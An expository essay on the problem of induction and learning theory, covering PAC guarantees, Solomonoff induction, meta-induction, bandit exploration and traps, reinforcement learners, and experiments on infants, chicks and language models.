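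1. A hypothesis that is wrong in more than a share ε of cases has a chance below 1 − ε of fitting one random example. Its chance of fitting m of them is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), where e is about 2.718.
2. The list contains at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
3. This chance is no greater than δ once m is at least (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ).

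With 1,000 hypotheses, a maximum error of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 10 × ln(20,000), or just over 99, so 100 examples are enough. A million hypotheses require only 169.

The advantage disappears if the learner allows every possible labelling. There are 2^N ways to divide N kinds of berry into safe and poisonous, so the formula gives about 6.9 × N + 30 examples, which is 724 for 100 kinds and 65 for the valley's five. The formula gives a sufficient number, so a large value doesn't prove that fewer examples would fail. The proof comes from the table of completions, which shows that without any restriction, the answers for untried kinds remain as open as they were at the start.

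A list of hypotheses can be infinite and still be restrictive enough. Suppose the learner believes that berries are safe if and only if they are wider than some width, but she doesn't know which. There are infinitely many possible widths, but every hypothesis on her list rules out finding a narrow berry that is safe and a wider one that is poisonous, so some evidence would fit none of them. The usual measure of a list's flexibility is its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of cases for which the list includes every possible labelling (Sterkenburg 2024, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*). The list of widths has a VC dimension of one. For yes-or-no questions, a learner can have a guarantee like the one above exactly when the VC dimension of her list is finite.

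The true hypothesis may also be missing from the list. The learner can then adopt whichever hypothesis makes the fewest errors on her examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a guarantee that this rule's expected error exceeds that of the best hypothesis on the list by at most √(ln|H|/2m). For |H| = 1,000 hypotheses and m = 1,000 examples, the excess is at most about six percentage points. If the best hypothesis on the list is wrong 40 per cent of the time, she may end up with one that is wrong 46 per cent of the time, and more examples won't bring her below 40 per cent.

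### Justification relative to a list

Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that learning theory justifies many rules only relative to a set of hypotheses. Such a rule needs both data and hypotheses as inputs, so it makes little sense to ask whether it works in general. But for any given list of hypotheses, the rule that picks the one with the fewest errors on the data approaches the best on the list, while the rule that picks the one with the most errors approaches the worst. So the two rules aren't equally justified, even though each has an inductive bias once someone supplies the list. A learner who has reason to think her list is good also has reason to think the first rule will work well for her.

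This fits the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Hume thought that all reasoning from experience relies on one assumption, that nature is uniform. Sober replies that every inference from experience needs some assumption, but different inferences may need different ones, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is everyone's mother. The forager assumes that berries that look the same have the same effects, and a person estimating a coin's bias assumes that the bias doesn't change between tosses. People can question these assumptions one at a time, which is closer to real inquiry than debating whether nature is uniform.

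Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have answered Hume. The evidence for each local assumption comes from an earlier inference that relied on other assumptions, so the regress continues. Their result shows what a learner can conclude once she has a list, but not which list to use.

### Does simplicity settle the choice?

Many scientists would advise a learner to prefer simple hypotheses, a principle known as Occam's razor. Sterkenburg defends a version of this advice without assuming that the truth is simple. He argues that a learner who wants a guarantee should use a simple set of hypotheses, meaning one with a low VC dimension, because she then has a stronger guarantee that her errors on the examples she has seen will probably be a good guide to her later errors. If the set is too narrow, she will probably make many errors both on those examples and later, and can tell that something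 is wrong. She therefore has to use her prior knowledge to limit how far she simplifies.

The argument applies to sets, and it can't rank two sets of equal size. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with the 19 numbers. One set contains all formulas of the form ax + b, and another contains all those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each has 361 members. The first includes the formula that leaves every number unchanged, and the second includes the odd one that turns 0 into 9. A learner who uses one set will usually do badly if the truth is in the other. People's feeling that the second set is contrived is part of their inductive bias, and the theory doesn't support it.

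Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument in a sequel. A learner who is unwilling to commit to one small set of hypotheses can arrange several sets from simple to complex. She then adds to each hypothesis's errors a penalty that grows with the complexity of its set, and chooses the hypothesis with the lowest total. She needs the penalty to have any guarantee when she considers so many hypotheses, and she can accept it while believing that the truth may well be complicated.

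Large neural networks, the systems behind most modern AI, don't fit this theory. They consider so many hypotheses that the guarantees become empty, and they often fit their training data perfectly, yet they do well on new cases. Some researchers explain this by saying that training favours the simplest of the hypotheses that fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that this explanation relies on the simplicity of individual hypotheses, which no theorem connects with success on new cases. Calling the preference "simplicity" makes it look like the familiar principle, when it is a further assumption about the data. The networks' success is good evidence that their preferences suit the data people give them, but we still need to explain what those preferences are and why they suit the data.

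### Where the assumptions come from

Reasons can affect which hypotheses a learner considers. Suppose the visitor has read in a botany book that plants of the same family are usually alike in whether they are safe or poisonous. He therefore ignores hypotheses that put safe and poisonous plants in the same family, and his list shrinks from 1,000 to 10. By the formula above, he now needs 53 examples instead of 100. But the botanists who wrote the book learned about plant families from their own examples, using their own assumptions.

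The forager might acquire the same restriction by trial and error if she had lived in several valleys and found that families were alike in each. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that learning which assumptions to make is itself a learning problem, to which the no-free-lunch theorems apply. Even if the forager knew every berry in ten valleys, every possible arrangement of the eleventh would be consistent with her knowledge, so to predict it she has to assume that the valleys resemble one another. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues similarly that any procedure for deciding whether a statistical framework is adequate rests on choices of its own.

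Evolution faces the same limit, as Ebtekar and colleagues show with an imaginary population. Each creature computes a function that takes a number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. Every day a number comes up, and only the creatures that return that same number survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will answer correctly when a new number comes up on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection has removed the creatures that got the first three numbers wrong, but it hasn't improved the population's answers to any other number.

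A slight initial bias changes the result. Suppose that one creature in a thousand always copies its input and that the functions of the rest are evenly distributed. All the copiers survive the first three days, but only one in 6,859 of the others does. Copiers then make up about 87 per cent of the survivors, and about 88 per cent of all survivors pass the fourth test. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution began with such a bias, because molecules form simple mechanisms more readily than complicated ones.

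Earlier learning and evolution can supply an individual with assumptions, but they can't supply the first ones. Those need not have been reasons, because a population of molecules can have a bias that nobody chose, and the bias can have effects without being justified. Reliabilists and internalists have long disagreed about whether a creature that inherits such a bias is entitled to the resulting beliefs. Learning can begin without reasons, which can play a part once a learner is able to question her assumptions. Finding out how much a human baby inherits requires studies of newborns.

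### A predictor that includes every program

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to avoid choosing a restrictive list. His predictor combines the predictions of every possible computer program, giving shorter programs more weight at the start and then shifting weight towards those that predict well.

Solomonoff's method combines the predictions of many programs, giving each a starting weight. Its guarantee limits regret, which is how much worse a learner has done than the best available method would have done. Suppose a predictor loses log₂(1/p) points when it gives probability p to what actually happens, so that a fifty-fifty guess loses one point. If a program starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the combined predictor gives any sequence of events at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the program gives it. Its total loss therefore never exceeds the program's by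 more than ten points, even after a million predictions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Rathmanner and Hutter, presents the method as proof that general learning is possible for a learner who assumes that the world has some structure but not what kind.

Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that the method fails to deliver this. Putnam's construction shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. The mathematician Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's idea rigorous by including programs that may stop producing output, which makes some of the quantities easier to approximate. But a computer can still only produce a series of estimates of each prediction that eventually settles down, with no way to tell how close the current estimate is. Anyone using the method must stop at some estimate and act on it. If she uses a computable procedure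 to decide when to stop, she is following a computable rule, which will fail to learn some computable sequence.

Sterkenburg's other main objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages can change the probability of a particular sequence of events by any factor. For any computable method, someone could even design a language in which it counts as a rough version of Solomonoff's. Advice to approximate the universal predictor therefore excludes no computable method, and he thinks researchers would do better to ask what biases their methods have and which data those biases suit.

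Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the method can't run on a computer and that nothing is simple in an absolute sense. They propose measuring programs from the learner's "information vantage point", which includes everything she already has access to. Someone who has memorized *Hamlet* can specify the text by its title, but someone without access to it would need every word. They prove that, apart from a fixed constant, another predictor can do better than theirs only to the extent that its program contains information about the data that the learner lacks. For example, a program containing next year's sports results would predict them better, but nobody can write it now.

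This is a good answer to the objection about languages, since people with different information should make different predictions. It doesn't remove the difficulty about computation, because the guarantee is for a predictor with unlimited time. It also doesn't promise accuracy. Ebtekar and colleagues say only that no realistic alternative would be substantially better. Their title makes a stronger claim, that understanding generalization *requires* universal induction. They base this on what they call preliminary evidence that modern AI systems approximate universal induction. Sterkenburg discusses some of this evidence, a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues found that randomly chosen settings of a neural network favour functions with short descriptions. He finds this interesting but thinks it identifies another particular bias. A forager has to decide about berries within seconds,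 so she too needs a bias more specific than a preference for short programs of any running time.

### Following the best available methods

Another way to escape starts from Reichenbach's argument that induction will succeed if any method can. Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019), in *Epistemic Engineering*, explains that this argument justified too many methods, since infinitely many find the right long-run frequency. It also covered too few cases, because someone such as a clairvoyant might predict events successfully even if the events' frequency never settled.

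The philosopher Gerhard Schurz therefore applies induction to methods instead of events, an approach he calls meta-induction (*In Search for Optimal Methods*, 2023). The learner records how well each available method has predicted and bases her predictions on that record. If clairvoyants predict better than scientists, she will come to follow the clairvoyants.

Copying the method that has been most successful so far can fail. Suppose there are two forecasters, Ada and Ben, and whoever is ahead makes the next mistake while the other is right. When they are level, Ada makes the mistake. Someone who copies the leader, and copies Ada when they are level, is wrong every time, although Ada and Ben are each right half the time.

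Schurz's method avoids this by taking a weighted average. Suppose there are 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, and that each prediction is a number between 0 and 1. The loss in a round is the distance between the prediction and the outcome. The argument for the guarantee runs as follows:

1. Every method starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the learner multiplies its weight by e^(−0.136 × loss), so that methods with larger losses lose influence faster.
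2. At the end, the total weight is at least that of the best method, which is e^(−0.136 × its total loss).
3. The total weight can't stay high if the learner does badly, since her predictions are the weighted average. By a standard inequality, it ends at no more than 10 × e^(−0.136 × her total loss + 2.3).
4. Together these limits imply that her total loss exceeds that of the best method by at most about 34.

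Her average regret is therefore at most about 0.034 per round. In general the limit is √(ln(m)/(2n)) for m methods and n rounds. For this version she must know the number of rounds in advance, because 0.136 depends on it. Schurz gives a version without this requirement, with a limit of 1.77 × √(ln(m)/n), or about 0.085 in this case.

The limit has the same form as the one for a learner who picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors, but it doesn't require the examples to come at random from a fixed source. It holds for every sequence of events, including one that Putnam might construct against the learner. On such a sequence she loses at least 0.5 in every round, so the limit implies that each of her ten methods loses at least 0.466 per round on average. Some other rule would predict the sequence perfectly, but it isn't among her ten.

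Schurz uses this result to defend ordinary induction in two steps. The first is a mathematical proof that meta-induction is the best policy for using whatever methods are available. The second is the observation that inductive methods have so far done better than guessing, clairvoyance or expecting the opposite of the past. A meta-inductivist is therefore justified in continuing to favour them. Schurz says the argument isn't circular, because the first step doesn't rely on experience.

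The guarantee, like a proof of convergence, is a reason to adopt a policy, but it is less clear that it is a reason to believe the next prediction. Suppose an inductive method has been right for 1,000 rounds and fails from then on. The learner will keep following it and making errors until some rival's record catches up, yet her regret will remain within the limit throughout.

Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that meta-induction is a kind of free lunch, and attributes this to correlations between the errors of different algorithms. The no-free-lunch theorems still hold, because averaged over all sequences of yes-or-no events, the meta-inductivist loses 0.5 per round, like every other learner. She loses much less when some available method does well, so she must lose slightly more on other sequences. Wolpert also objects that Schurz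 favours a weighting of possible worlds that conflicts with experiments in physics. Schurz replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) that meta-induction isn't tied to any weighting.

A learner who uses meta-induction still needs starting assumptions, because the methods she compares have their own. Schurz acknowledges that the learner can't succeed unless some of those methods are competent. If a forager can choose only between her own habits, a neighbour's advice and a field guide, and all three are wrong about the berries in a new valley, following the best of them won't keep her safe.

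The guarantee also assumes that she finds out what happened in every round, whatever she predicted. A forager who leaves a berry on the bush doesn't find out what would have happened if she had eaten it. Schurz notes that versions of the guarantee exist for learners who see only the results of their own choices, with slightly larger regrets. In these versions the learner must sometimes choose an option regardless of its record, which is dangerous if one option is a deadly berry.

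## Simulated learners and the cost of learning by acting

A learner who has to act to get evidence may never make the observation that would correct her, because she decides what to try.

### Two levers

Suppose a machine has two levers. Each pull of the left lever pays a coin with probability 0.6, and each pull of the right lever with probability 0.5. The learner doesn't know these probabilities, and after each pull she sees only what that lever paid.

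She might pull each lever once and from then on always pull the one with the better record. There is a 40 per cent chance that the left lever pays nothing on its first pull and a 50 per cent chance that the right one pays, so both happen one time in five. The right lever's record then stays above zero, so she never pulls the left lever again and goes on believing that it is worse. If she could see what both levers would have paid each time, she would soon discover her mistake.

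She does better if she tests both levers for a while before she settles on one. Suppose she pulls each lever n times and then compares the averages:

1. The true averages differ by 0.1, so the right lever can look as good as the left only if chance wipes out that whole difference.
2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. It puts the chance of this happening at no more than e^(−n × 0.1²), which is e^(−0.01n).
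3. With 300 pulls of each lever, this is e^(−3), or just under 5 per cent.

The real chance is below 1 per cent, because the inequality also has to hold for less favourable payoffs. The 300 pulls of the right lever cost her about 30 coins compared with pulling the left one every time. A smaller difference costs more to detect. If the levers paid 0.51 and 0.5, by the same calculation she would need to pull each one 30,000 times, which would cost her about 300 coins.

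Computer scientists call this the conflict between exploration and exploitation. The learner can find out more about the lever that seems worse only by pulling it, and each such pull probably gives up some reward. How long she should test depends on how many pulls she has left. With only ten, a long test is pointless. With a million, she can pull each lever 1,400 times, which gives up about 140 coins and leaves at most one chance in a million of settling on the wrong lever. A young forager therefore has more reason to experiment than an old one, even if they have the same evidence about berries.

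Learners can also benefit from choosing their own evidence. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked 306 adults to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. In the harder version, the machine worked only when all the right objects were on it together. Among people who chose their own tests, 69 per cent identified the objects exactly, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched the same tests and results. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and 12 per cent succeeded. The watchers had the same evidence as the people who chose the tests, so the difference must lie in how each group used it. Perhaps a test is most useful to someone who already has the question it answers in mind. The third group's score is harder to interpret, because results that don't match one's own test may be confusing.

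Learners also get more information from some failures than from others. *On the Complexity of Trial and Error* (Bei, Chen and Zhang, 2012) studies learners who find out which requirement a failed attempt broke, but not what that requirement is. A drug trial can be like this when a patient gets a headache and nobody knows which ingredient caused it. Someone who wants to pair up n people so that no two of them would rather be with each other than with their partners needs at most about n² log n attempts, even if she knows nobody's preferences at the start. But finding which of n unknown numbers add up to a target takes a number of attempts that grows like 2^n, whatever strategy the learner uses. With 30 numbers, that is about a billion attempts.

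### Traps

So far, a learner who chose wrongly has lost only a coin or an attempt. A trap is an action whose bad result the learner cannot undo, so learning from it cannot help.

Suppose a forager is lost in a cave with two identical doors. One leads outside and the other opens onto a deep shaft, and she will starve if she chooses neither. In one possible world the left door is fatal, and in the other the right door is. She has the same evidence in both worlds, so any rule she follows for choosing a door must give the same probability, p, of choosing the left one. Her chance of dying is p in the first world and 1 − p in the second. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds her chance of dying is at least one half.

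In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the learner can neither ignore it nor safely try it. Repeated testing increases the risk. If each pull of a lever has a 1 per cent chance of killing the learner, she has about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 300 pulls.

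Testing alone can't be a general route to true belief for an individual, because it works only for questions on which she can survive being wrong. Traps also make a record of success misleading. If a hundred foragers each toss a coin to choose between two doors, one of which is deadly, about fifty get out, and every one of them now has a true belief about which door is safe. The method would look excellent to anyone who counted only the survivors' beliefs, because the foragers who chose wrongly are dead.

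A learner can avoid traps in two ways. One is to make errors less harmful. A forager who touches a new berry to her tongue before eating a handful may get a sore mouth instead of dying, provided that small doses of the poison have noticeable effects. The other is to get a warning before acting. The warning need not be a reason the learner can state, since a bird that hatches with an aversion to striped berries is also protected. A forager whose neighbour tells her that a berry is deadly does have a reason to leave it alone, though the neighbour may know this only because somebody once ate it and died. A group can therefore learn about a trap by trial and error even though the person who falls into it learns nothing, as long as the survivors notice the death and pass on the news.

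Most theorists who study learners that act avoid the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. Some let the learner return to the starting point periodically. Others measure regret only from her current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that by this measure a learner already in Hell is doing perfectly, since nothing she does there makes any difference. Other researchers assume that the learner knows in advance which actions are catastrophic, or knows at least one safe way to behave.

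Plaut and colleagues instead give the learner a mentor, who shows her what to do whenever she asks. She starts with no knowledge of her surroundings, asks for help in situations unlike any she has met, and otherwise relies on what she learned in similar ones. They prove that, even in a world with traps, her average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which she asks for help both shrink towards zero.

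The guarantee holds only if similar situations call for similar actions, so she could still fail in a deadly situation that closely resembles a safe one. It also weakens quickly as situations vary along more dimensions. With one dimension, the bound on her total shortfall over T steps grows like T to the power 3/4, and with five it grows like T to the power 11/12. Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.03 per step with one dimension and 0.3 with five. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that she will do better than her mentor, who may not be very good. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result for worlds with finitely many situations, in which the learner can eventually do as well as possible if the mentor acts safely and sometimes makes the best choice.

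Engineers face a milder version of the problem. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots that could get stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table. Their algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks a person to step in when the robot enters one. The person can put the object back, so the robot can recover from a mistake it couldn't undo alone.

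### Barrett's reinforcement learners

Traps limit what a simple learner can safely try. In his work on Humean learning, Barrett studies how far such a learner can get when errors do little harm. He models Hume's idea of custom with an agent who has an urn containing one ball for each option. She draws a ball at random and takes that option. If it succeeds, she puts the ball back with another of the same kind, and if it fails, she puts back only the ball she drew. Options that succeed thus become more likely, without the agent needing to know why. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike observed animals learning in much this way. A kitten that had to turn a button to escape from a box took less time over repeated trials.

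The economist Alan Beggs proved that if one option's expected payoff always exceeds every other option's by some constant factor greater than 1, an agent of this kind will settle on it with probability 1. The left lever meets this condition, since its expected payoff is 1.2 times the right lever's. She avoids the mistake of the learner who abandons the left lever after one bad pull, because the left lever's ball never leaves the urn.

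Simple reinforcement is not always the best rule. Barrett imagines an agent who looks for food in one of two boxes. In one version, the food stays in the same box for ten choices. The rule "win-stay, lose-shift", which sticks with a box until it turns out to be empty, finds the food 95 per cent of the time, because it can only be wrong on the first choice. Simple reinforcement finds it 74 per cent of the time. In the other version, the food is placed at random, two-thirds of the time in one box and one-third in the other. Over a thousand choices, simple reinforcement finds it 63 per cent of the time. Win-stay, lose-shift finds it only 55 per cent of the time, because it leaves the better box whenever it finds that box empty.

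Barrett proposes that an agent can use reinforcement to choose between learning rules. The agent fills a second urn with a ball for each rule, draws one to choose a rule for the next problem, and reinforces that rule according to how well it did. In the limit, the agent will almost certainly come to use win-stay, lose-shift for the problem with the fixed box, but this can take a very long time. Barrett simulated 1,000 agents, each facing 10,000 ten-choice problems, and only about 36 per cent used the better rule more than nine-tenths of the time. After a million problems the figure was 67 per cent. A forager who met one such problem a day would need 27 years to get through the first 10,000. Barrett notes that agents who also reinforce negatively on failure often learn much faster, but it is harder to prove anything about them.

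The same mechanism can lead an agent to rely on other people. In Barrett's example, King Croesus consults seven oracles and reinforces those that answer correctly. If one oracle is always more reliable than the others by a constant factor, he will almost certainly learn to consult it. The guarantee fails if the oracle at Delphi is the best on weekdays and the worst at weekends and the king can choose when to ask. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* develops a similar model, in which agents come to defer to good experts without reasoning about anyone's track record. The paper leaves open whether their trust is justified.

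Barrett thinks an agent might even adopt explicit reasoning through reinforcement. In the Monty Hall game, a prize is in one of three boxes. The contestant picks one, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty box from the other two and offers her a switch. Switching wins two times in three. A reinforcement learner will discover this from its wins and losses. An agent who can represent the rules of the game and apply probability theory can work it out, and if she sees that calculating helps her win, reinforcement will lead her to calculate.

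This doesn't derive reasoning from trial and error alone, because the urn must contain a ball for calculation before she can draw it. Barrett's results cover any finite set of rules that the agent considers, but he says she must be lucky enough to consider a good one and able to carry it out. Reinforcement explains why she keeps using probability theory, but not how it became an option for her. Schurz's meta-inductivist also depends on a supplied list. Barrett suggests that if an agent applies a rule in slightly different ways, reinforcement may improve the rule itself. Small variations might then add up to a rule quite unlike the original, as they do in evolution, but his simulations of the two boxes don't show this.

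Calculation also lets the agent adapt to new rules, which the habit of switching doesn't. Suppose a new host offers the switch only to contestants who have already picked the prize. A contestant who knows this rule and can reason about it will never switch, while one who has merely learned that switching usually wins will keep losing until the habit fades. Even if trial and error explains why the first contestant reasons, her reasons explain why she is right in a game she has never played.

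Barrett does not claim that this answers Hume's doubts about induction. He writes that there is "no magic" in the process and that a rule may stop working after being highly reliable for some purpose. His agents will tend to be confident in rules that have worked well for them, whether or not those rules will keep working.

### Robots that practised on infants' paths

Barrett's agents choose between prewritten rules. Researchers have also used simulated learners to study what sort of practice produces a flexible skill. Infants learning to walk take curving, stop-and-start paths even when nothing is in their way. Nobody can control how an infant practises all day, so Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018), in *Variety Wins*, used simulated soccer robots to test whether this variety helps.

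Researchers recorded the paths of 90 infants during 20 minutes of free play each, then joined stretches from 15 of the infants into an hour-long training course. A program adjusted 25 numbers that control a robot's walk, such as step height, rewarding progress towards each point on the path and penalizing falls. Robot teams trained on the infant paths, straight lines, circles or squares, and one team kept its initial settings. All teams had the same kicking and other skills. Each pair of teams played 1,000 matches.

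| Training | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' paths | 2,888 | 1,037 | 75 |
| Squares | 1,898 | 1,769 | 333 |
| Circles | 1,696 | 1,514 | 790 |
| Straight lines | 611 | 1,094 | 2,295 |
| None | 0 | 400 | 3,600 |

For a second tournament, Ossmy and colleagues sorted the other 75 infants into five groups according to how varied their paths were in shape, direction, length and number of stops. The team trained on paths from the group with relatively high variety in all four respects won 3,420 of its 5,000 matches and lost 54, while a team trained on straight lines won none.

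These results are good evidence that varied practice can prepare a learner for a task it has never practised, but weaker evidence that variety is the only cause. The infants' paths also included more turns, stops and sideways steps than a straight line does, and soccer players need these movements. The thousand matches show reliably which team walks better, but each course produced only one set of 25 numbers, so luck during training may account for some of the smaller differences.

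The robots also followed paths recorded from infants instead of exploring on their own. Engineers had supplied a working method of walking, and training only adjusted it. The robots lost points when they fell, whereas a real fall might have broken a leg. The study therefore supports the trial-and-error account of how a skill improves when the learner starts with a working design and errors do little harm.

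### When a prediction counts as knowledge

A robot can walk well without believing anything. Some researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, want to go further and build all of a machine's knowledge from predictions of what it will sense if it acts in certain ways. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, ask what would make such a prediction knowledge. A reliabilist might answer that it must be accurate often enough.

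Kearney and Pilarski test this answer on a robotic arm controlled by a person. Two programs learned to predict the elbow's angle over roughly the next two and a half seconds. One program's output just followed the current angle, while the other's rose and fell before the angle did. The first program had the smaller error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. If accuracy were all that mattered, it would be the better candidate for knowledge, although they say it isn't really predicting.

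For example, suppose the arm moves only 5 per cent of the time. A program that always forecasts "no change" will be right 95 per cent of the time but miss every movement, so it would give no useful warning to a person whose artificial limb relied on it.

Kearney and Pilarski conclude, partly from Brandom's argument about the fake barns, that reliability is not enough for knowledge. A reliabilist can answer that the arm example shows only that they measured the wrong thing. If the question is when the elbow will move, they should score the programs just before it moves, and the second program will probably do better. This is a fair reply, but it means that which program is better depends on what the prediction is for. In the working systems Kearney and Pilarski describe, including bionic limbs and laser welding, engineers decide what to predict and how to use the result. A machine that had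 to decide this for itself would need a way to tell which of its accurate predictions were worth having.

### Children and language models

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that children learn both by testing the world and from what others say, whereas large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, learn only in the second way. In one of their studies, participants were given problems such as drawing a circle without a compass, with a choice of a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object, here the round-bottomed teapot, in 85 per cent of problems, and adults in 96 per cent. GPT-4, the best model, did so in 76 per cent, and the other models in between 9 and 59 per cent. Four-year-olds could also work out by experiment which blocks made a machine light up, while models that received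 the children's evidence in words could not. Yiu and colleagues add that other kinds of AI system, which act on the world and revise their models of it, are closer to what children do.

Newer models do much better on causal tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on every trial of the easier version of the machine that Samiei and colleagues built. On the harder version, it found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, compared with 34 of the 51 adults. Weaker models did far worse on that version, and one solved only a single trial. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports earlier findings that language models, like adults, tend to assume that any one of the right objects is enough. In *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), people and models had to find three ways to open a door in a virtual room by moving levers. Gemini 3 Flash always found all three, in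 about 9 attempts on average, while people succeeded 65 per cent of the time and averaged about 21 attempts. When people moved to a new room with the same hidden structure, they found their first solution in about 5 attempts instead of 9, but no model found its first solution significantly faster after reading the solutions to an earlier room.

Even stronger evidence comes from games without instructions, where a player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9 per cent when the model could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 per cent when it could keep only its own notes. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the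 scores of older models by making them write each game's rules as a program and test it against what they observed, which took GPT-5.6 Sol from 13 to 95 per cent on the public games. So the best language models can now do more than pass on what others have said, at least in games with fixed rules and goals. The distinction between testing and transmission is still useful, because these models improved when they could test and revise their ideas. Their scores don't show what a model could learn from text alone, since developers also train models by reinforcement, as Yiu and colleagues noted in 2023.

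## How much newborns know before they learn

The simulated learners started with a list of options or a working way of walking that their designers had given them. If a baby or a newly hatched bird also starts life with true expectations about the world, its own trials can't explain why those expectations are true.

Empiricists such as Hume and the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke thought people get their knowledge from experience, using abilities that work for any subject. Nativists think some knowledge is innate, meaning it is present from the start or develops without information from outside. Cain gives two arguments for nativism in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*. First, learning takes time and can be deadly, so animals have probably evolved innate knowledge of things that matter for survival and never change. Second, children show some knowledge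 so early that they could hardly have had the experiences needed to learn it.

### Core knowledge of objects and number

The American psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke think that humans have evolved several systems of "core knowledge", each for one part of the world. Carey lists three, which deal with objects, beings with minds, and number. Spelke adds others, such as one for places. The object system treats a moving thing as a solid body that holds together, follows a continuous path and still exists when it is out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had thought that children learn at eight or nine months that hidden things still exist, because younger infants don't search for them.

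Carey's evidence includes a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, which Cain describes. Four-month-old infants watched a screen swing 180 degrees, up from a table and over, until they were bored. The experimenters then put a block where the screen would hit it. In one event, the screen hid the block and stopped against it. In the other, they secretly removed the block, so the screen seemed to pass through the space the block had filled. The infants looked longer at this second, impossible event, which suggests that they expected the hidden block to still be there. In a similar experiment on number in 1992, Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen and visibly added a second doll. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two.

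Empiricists reply that simpler abilities can explain these results. The screen moves further in the impossible event, so infants may look longer because there is more to watch. Later experimenters have disagreed about whether infants also prefer the full swing when there is no block. In Wynn's experiment, an infant might keep track of each doll separately and notice that one is missing, without any idea of number. Two dolls also cover a larger area than one, and *Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks* notes that total area, the length of outlines and how far items spread out may influence judgements of number. Looking longer at one event shows that an infant distinguishes it from the other, but psychologists have to infer that she is surprised and what surprises her.

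Empiricists also argue that their theory is simpler, because everybody agrees that people learn, and innate knowledge would be a second source of knowledge that might not be needed. Cain answers that spiders spin webs without learning how, and that the rest of the body consists of specialized organs, so a brain without specialized parts would be the exception that needs explaining. That makes innate knowledge plausible, but we need experiments to find out whether humans have any.

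### Hiding an object from a chick

Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, which they can't do with a baby. A chick can see and walk within hours of hatching, and it becomes attached to the first moving thing it sees. This attachment is called imprinting. A researcher can therefore hatch a chick in the dark, let it imprint on an object, hide the object and watch where the chick goes.

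If a chick succeeds at a task without having had a certain experience, that experience wasn't necessary, although others may have been. Failure is harder to interpret, because the chick may have needed the missing experience to learn, or the strange upbringing may have damaged an ability it would otherwise have had.

In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) hid an object that chicks had imprinted on and let the chicks choose between two screens that differed in height, width or slant. The chicks consistently went to a screen that could have hidden the object. They did so even if they had never been able to touch or peck it, so they can't have learned by touch that it was solid.

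In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised eight chicks inside a virtual world. For four days, each chick saw a single object moving around a room with nothing to hide it. Then two screens rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one and stayed there for two minutes. In some trials, a screen moved in front of the object instead and appeared to carry it back to one side. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven did when the screen had moved. Their preference weakened in the second minute.

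In a second experiment, four chicks grew up seeing an object go behind one of two screens and come out from behind the same one. Four other chicks saw it come out from behind the opposite screen thousands of times, as though it had teleported, and never saw a normal reappearance. When the object then went behind a screen and stayed hidden, all eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the screen it had gone behind.

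The groups were tiny, but each chick in the first experiment completed more than 700 trials, so the individual results are reliable. It is less clear what they show about belief, because a chick that simply went to whichever screen last covered the object would behave the same way in both experiments without expecting anything about hidden objects. That rule doesn't explain the choices between screens of different sizes, which seem to require some idea of what a screen can hide. The review *Thinking chickens* also reports that chicks find it harder to predict where a ball will come to rest from the direction it was moving before it disappeared, and that they do better when the hidden object is a companion.

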